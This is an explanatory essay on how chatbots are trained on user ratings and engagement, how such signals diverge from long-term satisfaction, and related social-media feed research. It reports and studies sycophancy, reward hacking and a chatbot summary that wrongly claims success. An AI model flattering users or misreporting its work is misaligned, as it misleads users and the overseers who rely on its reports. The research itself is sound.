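# Training AI models on short-term user approval: how ratings and engagement diverge from long-term satisfaction

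## How user ratings and engagement become training signals

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so companies train the model further, and much of that training requires someone to judge which replies are good. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The method was in commercial use by January 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that models trained with humans in the loop had become the default for developers using its service.

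OpenAI had hired people to judge its models' replies. Chatbots have since gained hundreds of millions of users who also judge replies, for free, and a company can use their judgements for training in the same way. These judgements mostly measure *immediate approval*, a user's positive reaction to a reply at the time of reading it. A user can approve of a reply at first and later regret having followed it.

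### What a company can record

Users give some signals deliberately, by clicking a thumb up or down under a reply, leaving an emoji such as a heart, or writing a line about what went wrong. Sometimes the chatbot shows two replies to the same question and asks the user to pick one. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal that staff called "local user preference optimization".

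Other signals come from behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the character chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal is whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. The paper also mentions regenerated replies, where a user asks the chatbot to try again. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, adds the tone of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the next day. An *engagement metric* is a count of use, such as messages sent, time spent or days active, that a company treats as a sign of value. *Retention* is the share of users who are still active after a set period.

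A user's next message is often more informative than a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that, later in a conversation, more than half of what users write contains feedback on the previous reply. Most of this feedback is complaint, such as a rephrased request, a correction, or a reminder that a plot has no y-axis label, and praise is rare. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, instead recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of 59 online workers as they read replies. Adding this data raised a model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%.

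Nie and colleagues describe how paid annotators work at Meta. An annotator sees the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. The annotator answers set questions (such as whether the reply is a needless refusal or a recurring stock phrase), ranks pairs of replies by how engaging they are, and rewrites bad ones. Unlike users, who choose when to rate, annotators rate everything in the queue, following written guidelines. But they have no personal stake in the answer, because someone else needs help with the tax return or the failing marriage.

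Han and colleagues favor switching from annotators' feedback to users' because annotators' guidelines encode what researchers think people want. Nie and colleagues, at the same company, kept annotators' rankings as the main reward because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Supervised fine-tuning first produces a competent assistant by training the model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or earlier models. Human ratings enter at the next step, through a *reward model* trained to predict them.

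Write x for the conversation so far, y for a reply, and r(x, y) for the number the reward model gives that reply. Where the data are pairs, with one reply chosen (y₊) and one rejected (y₋), developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people choose y₊ at σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

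L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two replies equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen reply two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen reply two points lower. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reproduce the choices people made.

A thumbs-up or a heart concerns a single reply, so there is no pair to compare. Here the model, call it u, predicts whether the click happens. With s = 1 if it did and s = 0 if it did not, the loss is

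L = −[ s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

This second loss has two weaknesses. First, when the signal is a heart or a thumbs-up, a zero usually means that the user did nothing, not that they disliked the reply. Second, with single clicks, the model can lower its loss by learning which kinds of conversation attract clicks. Pairs avoid this because both replies answer the same message, so anything that depends only on the conversation drops out of the subtraction. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.

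Reinforcement learning comes last. The chatbot writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left alone, this would drag the model towards whatever odd text happens to score highest, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In simplified form, training maximises

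average of r(x, y) − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible replies, and is zero when they are identical. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the starting model. Under this objective, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds between any two replies by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap between their scores. When β is small, a small gap in scores therefore produces a very large change in behaviour. A smaller β means more *optimisation pressure*, which is how far training pushes a model from its starting point towards high reward. In Meta's version, Nie and colleagues measure divergence from a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so the reference point also moves during training.

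Real systems combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the reply, each with its own weight. Raising one weight reduces the influence of the other rewards. In April 2025 the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support.

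In a gentler method, the company generates several replies to each prompt, keeps the one that scores best, and uses the kept replies as examples for the next round of fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues ended up using their thumbs-up and continued-conversation models only for this kind of selection, because they judged them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

### The same signals, used again to choose a version

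Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company usually runs an *A/B test*, a randomised comparison in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta typically gave each group 10% of traffic for a week and measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Nie and colleagues define breadth as the share of days on which a user shows up, averaged over users, and depth as the average amount of use among those who showed up. The result is a percentage "lift" over the old version. If the old version's users were active on 2.0 days of the week on average and the new version's on 2.1, the lift in breadth is 5%.

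Random assignment makes an A/B test good evidence about cause. If the groups are large and one of them clicks more hearts, the new version is very probably the reason. But the test can't show that more hearts are a worthwhile goal, and a seven-day window misses problems that take a month to appear. If a company also trains the model to get more thumbs-up and then tests it by counting thumbs-up, the test checks only whether the training worked. Any bias in the ratings affects both the training and the test, so the test won't reveal it.

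### Three judgements of the same reply

Companies collect immediate approval in bulk, but not later satisfaction or reflective endorsement. *Later satisfaction* is the user's rating of the same help after living with its consequences, such as after sending the letter, taking the job or running the code. *Reflective endorsement* is the judgement a user would give when informed, unhurried and thinking about their own goals.

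Ratings, engagement and long-term satisfaction often agree. Someone who asks for a recipe conversion and gets the right number of grams is unlikely to judge the answer differently later. The three diverge when the help concerns a person's plans, beliefs or relationships. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for chatbots trained for long-term well-being, gives the example of an athlete who is in pain during a session and proud of it afterwards. A rating taken during the session would be negative, even though the athlete later values it.

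Researchers can't observe reflective endorsement directly, because it is a judgement under conditions that never fully hold. A user surveyed a month later may have forgotten the exchange or never learned that the advice was wrong, and hasn't seen the reply the chatbot could have given instead. Researchers can get closer by telling people what happened and giving them time to think, but the answers are still only evidence of reflective endorsement. Engagement is less direct evidence because it contains no judgement. People return to a chatbot because it helped, but also out of habit or loneliness.

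### Why the judgements come apart

People like being agreed with, and Anderson and colleagues argue that when raters reward affirmation, training blurs the difference between comforting someone and telling them they are right. Side-by-side comparisons may add to the problem. Fortune quoted the view that more flattering answers probably win these comparisons, but that users come to hate flattery once it is everywhere. Both can be true because each comparison scores a single reply, so it doesn't measure how tedious repeated compliments become.

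Users also rate advice before they see its consequences. Someone who asks about a business plan may give the answer a thumbs-up months before learning whether the plan worked, and nothing links that outcome to the rating. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem in which feedback gets sparser and noisier as the horizon lengthens, so training relies on whatever signal is dense and available. A smaller version of the problem occurs within a single conversation. Nie and colleagues noticed that users seldom give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and instead give it to the concrete answer at the end. A model fitted to those ratings scores wordy answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer good.

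Users can also approve replies whose errors they cannot see. For an experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in chatbot replies. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition and deletes every account, but the sentence around it reads just as smoothly. A user who does not know the database language would thank the chatbot for either version. Users approve what looks correct, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that their reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Approval is an even weaker sign of correctness when a chatbot edits files or sends messages for the user, because the user rates a closing summary of work they did not watch. A summary that wrongly reports success can earn the same thumbs-up as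 a true one.

Finally, few users rate anything, and those who do rate at unusual moments. At Meta, for instance, only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common, so pleasantries are rewarded for the help that came before them. Liu and colleagues found that the requests leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users tend to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. In one of their two datasets, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. A company that simply promotes praised replies would promote some replies from those exchanges.

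### An invented example, and Goodhart's law

Suppose 100 users ask a chatbot for its opinion on a plan with a serious flaw, and it can reply in one of three ways. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| Reply | Thumbs-up on reading | Users who endorse it a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering: praises the plan | 80 | 40 |
| Candid: names the flaw | 65 | 60 |
| Confused: misreads the question | 10 | 5 |

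The candid reply scores 20 points higher on later satisfaction, shown in the right-hand column, but training on the left-hand column favours the flattering one. Under the mechanics above, a reward model that fits the thumbs ratings exactly scores each reply by its log-odds of a thumbs-up, which are 1.39 for flattery and 0.62 for candour. If the chatbot starts out giving both replies equally often, the ideal trained model flatters 68% of the time with β at 1, and about 2,150 times for every candid reply with β at 0.1. At the lower setting, average thumbs-up per 100 users rise from 72.5 to 80, which would count as a success in an A/B test that measures them, while endorsements a month later fall from 50 to 40.

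Thumbs-up ratings are still a reasonable measure in the ordinary sense. Across the three replies, they correlate with the later column at 0.84, and the confused reply ranks last. The failure comes from choosing the reply with the highest thumbs-up score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Thumbs-up ratings are a *proxy*, a measurable signal used in place of the thing one cares about. A proxy can track that thing well over the usual range but diverge from it at the highest scores, which are the ones optimisation seeks. *Reward hacking* means raising the score in ways that don't serve its intended purpose.

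In practice, training relies on more than one proxy, and any of them can fail. For the twelfth version of Meta's character model, the reward model fitted to user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, Nie and colleagues report that engagement depth was 2.9% lower. The predicted reaction did not match the measured behaviour, which is a separate problem from whether that behaviour was good for users.

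### The case for using the signal

User feedback is still valuable, and a company could not easily buy a substitute. Even when a small share of users click, there are so many conversations that the feedback is plentiful. It comes from the people the product is for, asking about their own affairs. It also correlates somewhat with what they do afterwards. Han and colleagues found that a thumbs-up rate ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and a thumbs-down rate ten points higher went with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and staying active is itself a proxy for long-term satisfaction, but they would be unlikely if users rated at random.

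Complaints look more trustworthy than praise. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the bottom row of the invented table illustrates this. People may be easily charmed, but they generally notice when a reply has missed the question. Users who write a complaint can also say what to fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which the user had objected to a reply, and had models revise the reply with and without seeing the objection. Seeing it raised the share of cases resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The test favors revisions made with the objection in view, because an AI judge scored each revision on whether it addressed that objection. The judge also agreed only weakly with human checkers on these real conversations. On replies with planted faults, where the checkers agreed with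 it closely, the share resolved rose from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

Using complaints to improve training has proved harder. Liu and colleagues left out praise and trained on replies rewritten to address users' objections, which helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The way researchers score the results may be part of the reason. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which the large model fixed the problem only when given the user's objection, and asked an AI judge to choose between the revisions made with and without it. The judge picked the reply that fixed the problem 34% of the time.

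## Social media feeds: what users click on and what they say they want

Social media companies were training on momentary behaviour years before chatbot companies were, and outside researchers have measured the results much more thoroughly. A typical feed algorithm predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or linger on each post in a pool, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Economists would call this ranking by *revealed preference*, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want, rather than *stated preference*, which is what they say they want when asked.

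### Facebook's 2018 weights

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents seen by Metz, a CNN Business reporter. The company responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which it added to its ranking in early 2018. The metric gave each type of interaction a number of points and took account of how the people involved were connected. A like was worth 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment 15 to 30, according to leaked figures in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that emoji reactions, including the angry face, at one time earned five times as many points as a like.

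Arguments produce a lot of comments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described a complaint to Facebook from the head of BuzzFeed after a BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or fought each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the Journal's finding that Facebook staff thought the company's 2018 algorithm change was making the platform angrier, and that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook replied that it had meant to improve people's experience by promoting posts that start conversations.

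Memos and a publisher's complaint can't isolate what the weights did, but what they describe looks a lot like Goodhart's law.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can end up serving content that users click on but say they don't want, even if its only goal is to make them happy, so the advertising business isn't the only cause. The paper compares the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips and want more, or they may be unable to stop eating them and hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

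Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. While the deliberate self is interested, each item gives it an average value of v, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Each item has probability p, which the model calls the "moreishness" of the content, of hooking the impulsive self. When that happens, the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. The deliberate self can close the app only after an item that doesn't hook the impulsive self.

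On average, then, a session contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted, followed by p/(1 − p) items that the user did not. Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W, and each unwanted one loses W:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self can foresee this average. If it is negative, the user stays away altogether. Here is what happens with v at 3 and W at 1:

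| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A five-item session can be worth 1 or 10 to the user, and a platform that records only session length can't tell which. If only moreishness (p) varies, the longest sessions are worth nothing to the user. The platform can keep lengthening sessions by raising p as long as the user still gains something, but past 0.8 the user quits. The company's engagement chart would therefore climb steadily and then drop abruptly.

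More moreish content can sometimes be better for the user, though. If moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + 2p, value to the user rises from 4 to 5 as the session grows from two items to three. It later declines, reaching zero at about nine and a half items. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is close to ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it may either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as with a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

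The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's real ones. It also assumes that users correctly judge what a visit is worth, so nobody in the model is worse off for having the app, though real users might be. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. If a platform had pushed session length to the limit, one would expect users who quit to be no less happy, but in the model quitting can't make anyone happier.

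### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's (now X's) feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, an online crowd-working site. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week, followed at least 50 accounts, and agreed to install a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them, covering the page meanwhile so they couldn't read it. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in shuffled order.

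The researchers needed the chronological list for comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the researchers could attribute only the difference between the two lists to the algorithm.

| Outcome | Algorithm's list compared with chronological list, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
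| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

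The standard deviation here measures how much tweets in the chronological list varied. If anger followed a bell curve, +0.47 would place the algorithm's average tweet at about the 68th percentile of the chronological list. The algorithm also increased readers' sadness, anxiety and happiness, but by smaller amounts. When Milli and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 instead of readers to judge the tweets' tone and politics, the overall results were the same.

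The two bottom rows matter most here. In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But the participants barely preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and among political tweets they preferred the ones it hadn't chosen. That is hard to explain if engagement simply tracks what people want to see.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by scoring each one 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the participant had said yes, indifferent or no to seeing more like it, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty. This list was less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's, and happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other political side, in particular tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before,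 so participants were mostly rejecting attacks on their own side rather than hostility in general.

It seemed to help when the researchers broke ties by picking the less hostile tweet instead of picking at random. Hostility to the other side fell a lot, and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. The side effect may also be partly due to the small pool. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to promote.

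The audit has other limitations. Its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating every tweet in turn is not much like scrolling. Participants also answered right after reading, so although their answers took more thought than a click, the audit did not measure later satisfaction or reflective endorsement.

### Experiments since the audit

The mismatch has also appeared since Twitter became X. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and openness to change, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted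 from among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero (−0.04) for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation, which is the weight X gives to replies. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans), presumably because people often reply in order to disagree. Yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. BuzzFeed had complained about the same problem. The evidence for this explanation is more limited, since it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

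It is less clear whether a feed that annoys people also changes them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became somewhat more conservative. But the researchers found no effect on well-being or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. The worse feelings that Milli and colleagues recorded tweet by tweet may therefore not accumulate. Moving people off the algorithmic feed did not change their political attitudes, perhaps because they kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. If so, the algorithm still influences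 what they see in the chronological feed, which makes that feed an imperfect baseline.

More targeted changes do seem to shift feelings a little. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people during a ten-day study. Pushing down posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes made participants about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and less angry while scrolling. Pushing such posts up had roughly the opposite effects. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that X could show much less of this material without losing much engagement.

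The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The new feeds were arguably better for society, but participants reported a slightly worse experience (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts contradicting political stereotypes. In its summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* (Prosocial Ranking Challenge), the team suggests that reading more about the other side may just be depressing.

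### Should a platform believe the click or the answer?

People who defend clicks as a measure of what users want have a good case. Someone who tells a researcher that they want more science and fewer feuds loses nothing by being wrong about themselves or giving the respectable answer, while a click at least takes time. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones for this sort of reason.

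The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a test in which young adults spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and divided ten coins among the posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed. The test counts a conflict when someone engages with low-quality news but gives that kind of content one coin or none. However, one coin represents a tenth of an ideal feed, so a person who gives low-quality news one coin and clicks on one such post out of eight has acted almost in line with their stated preference.

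Discounting what users click on can also be paternalistic. People read infuriating things because they consider them important or enjoy a fight, and their anger doesn't mean they were wrong to read them. A company that discounts an adult's clicks because a wiser person would have chosen differently is substituting its own judgement for the user's, and it could justify almost anything this way. Alternatives to ranking by engagement can also do harm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that consenting Facebook and Instagram users whom researchers moved to chronological feeds during the 2020 election spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

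Users themselves report a conflict between what they click on and what they want, so researchers don't have to imagine what a wiser user would choose. Participants in the Twitter audit said they wanted the political tweets in the algorithm's list less than those in the chronological list. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested two recommenders on 6,488 people, one based on what people actually prefer and the other on what they would ideally prefer. The one based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought their time was better spent. The paternalism objection is much stronger against the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, which pursued a goal the researchers had chosen, than against asking people what they want and giving it to them.

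What people say about themselves is also informative. Chen (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared people's forecasts of their own film ratings with those of recommender systems. People's forecasts correlated with their eventual ratings at 0.69, against 0.34 for the MovieLens site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for other recommenders that learned from past ratings. The recommenders did about as well as people at ranking one person's films, and as well or better on old films with many ratings. The way people are asked matters too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who had described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to the baseline by 48% to 29%. With a structured manual method, the split was 33% to 28%, which is not a clear preference.

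A deeper problem with deferring to behaviour is that someone has to decide which behaviour to use. Epstein and colleagues found that following an account, liking a post and replying to it imply different preferences. When someone at Facebook decided that a comment was worth at least fifteen likes, they were already judging what users value without asking them.

Still, what people say they want can differ from what is good for them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 people on a miniature social media platform. Posts that attracted a lot of engagement often struck participants as interesting, high-quality and insightful, but also tended to leave them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs. Asking users would not have revealed this, because they liked the posts. Stated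 preferences deserve the most weight on questions users are well placed to answer, such as whether the last half hour was worth it, and much less on whether a post was true. Many platforms already use survey answers alongside engagement to rank posts, as participants from seven major platforms agreed at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), but answers are so scarce that engagement still dominates.

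### From feeds to chatbots

The two-selves model applies to chatbots with few changes. Ending a reply with a tempting offer to continue makes it more moreish. Spreading one message's worth of content over five makes the conversation longer and each message less valuable. A company that counts whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, as Meta does, would score both as successes. One difference is that continuing a chat usually means typing something, which gives the user's deliberate self more chances to stop than scrolling does.

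The results on likes and replies are harder to transfer to chatbots. Continuing a conversation resembles replying, and a heart or thumbs-up resembles a like, but hearts may not be the safer signal here. A like on X usually goes to something a person wrote for a wide audience, while a thumbs-up for a chatbot often goes to something it wrote about the user's own plan, essay or quarrel, so the user's wish to be told they are right can influence the click. Conflict draws reactions in political feeds, but a private conversation has no rival camp, and agreement is probably an easier way to get a positive reaction.

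The biggest difference between a feed and a chatbot is that a feed can only choose among posts that already exist. Publishers may learn to write for the ranking, as Facebook's researchers noticed, but that takes time and human effort. A chatbot writes its reply for one person, and training changes how it writes. Kleinberg and colleagues say their party analogy begins to fit less well if the host can engineer each chip to maximise how many the guests eat. They had in mind platforms choosing from a vast amount of content, but such a host is more like a chatbot.

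Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to check. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's choices with a plain chronological list, and Stray and colleagues could rearrange the feeds on three platforms with a browser extension. For a chatbot's reply, the nearest equivalent to the chronological list is what the same model would have written before its training on user approval, and usually only the company can produce that.

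## Preference data: whether human ratings cause flattery

OpenAI pointed to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it explained its sycophantic GPT-4o update. This fits the usual account that models learn to flatter because the people rating them like it. But open models trained on AI judges' preferences are sycophantic too, and some sycophancy appears before any preference training. The cause might be the ratings, the way training optimises for them, or an earlier stage of training.

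### What human raters chose

The best-known evidence that human ratings cause flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it, and repeated the user's mistake when the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. They also dropped correct answers when the user doubted them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The makers had trained all five using human feedback, so the researchers looked at what that feedback rewards.

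"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices with the other features held fixed. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from the fitting, about as well as a large preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

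Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which reply raters chose, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Agreement and truthfulness conflict only when the user is wrong, because a reply then can't do both.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95% of the time, but this comparison favored the persuasive reply because the bare correction gave no reasons. The model usually preferred the explained correction to the persuasive reply, though for the hardest misconceptions it still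 chose the persuasive reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, but they had an advantage over ordinary users because they weren't judging replies to their own misconceptions.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, the researchers generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. This made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem, although the same preference model did better still when the conversation opened with a request for truthful replies. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and misattributed poems both became more common. However, the model was already sycophantic when that stage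 began, and the researchers concluded that earlier training had probably contributed, so raters' liking for flattery is probably not the full explanation.

### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation should make sycophancy worse. They start from the rule given earlier, that ideal training multiplies the starting odds between two replies by e^(Δr/β). A small β therefore means strong optimisation pressure. (Their paper uses β for the inverse.) Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its replies. The reward model scores every agreeing reply 1.0 and every candid reply 0.8. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 30 to 70, by e^(0.2/β).

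| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 96% |

Real replies of the same kind don't all get the same score. Let p be the share of replies that agree at the start, M₁ the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies, M₀ the same average over candid replies, and Z the average over all replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that

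change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. If the model had agreed in 1% of replies instead of 30%, training at β = 0.1 would have raised that rate to 7%, not 76%. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before this stage is therefore partly protected from a biased reward.

M₁ and M₀ are averages of an exponential, so a few very high scores can dominate them. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies now score only 0.7 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 1.2. Agreeing replies then average 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 that candid replies score. With β at 1, training reduces agreement from 30% to 29%. With β at 0.1, agreement rises to 71%, because training now strongly favours the charming replies. A developer who checked only average scores, or tested only with a high β, would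 have concluded that the reward model was safe. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for generating N replies and keeping the best, where a larger N has a similar effect to a smaller β.

The theorems also connect the reward to the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score it 0.2 higher than the other reply. In the table above, that gap leads the chatbot to give the agreeing reply 96% of the time at the strongest setting.

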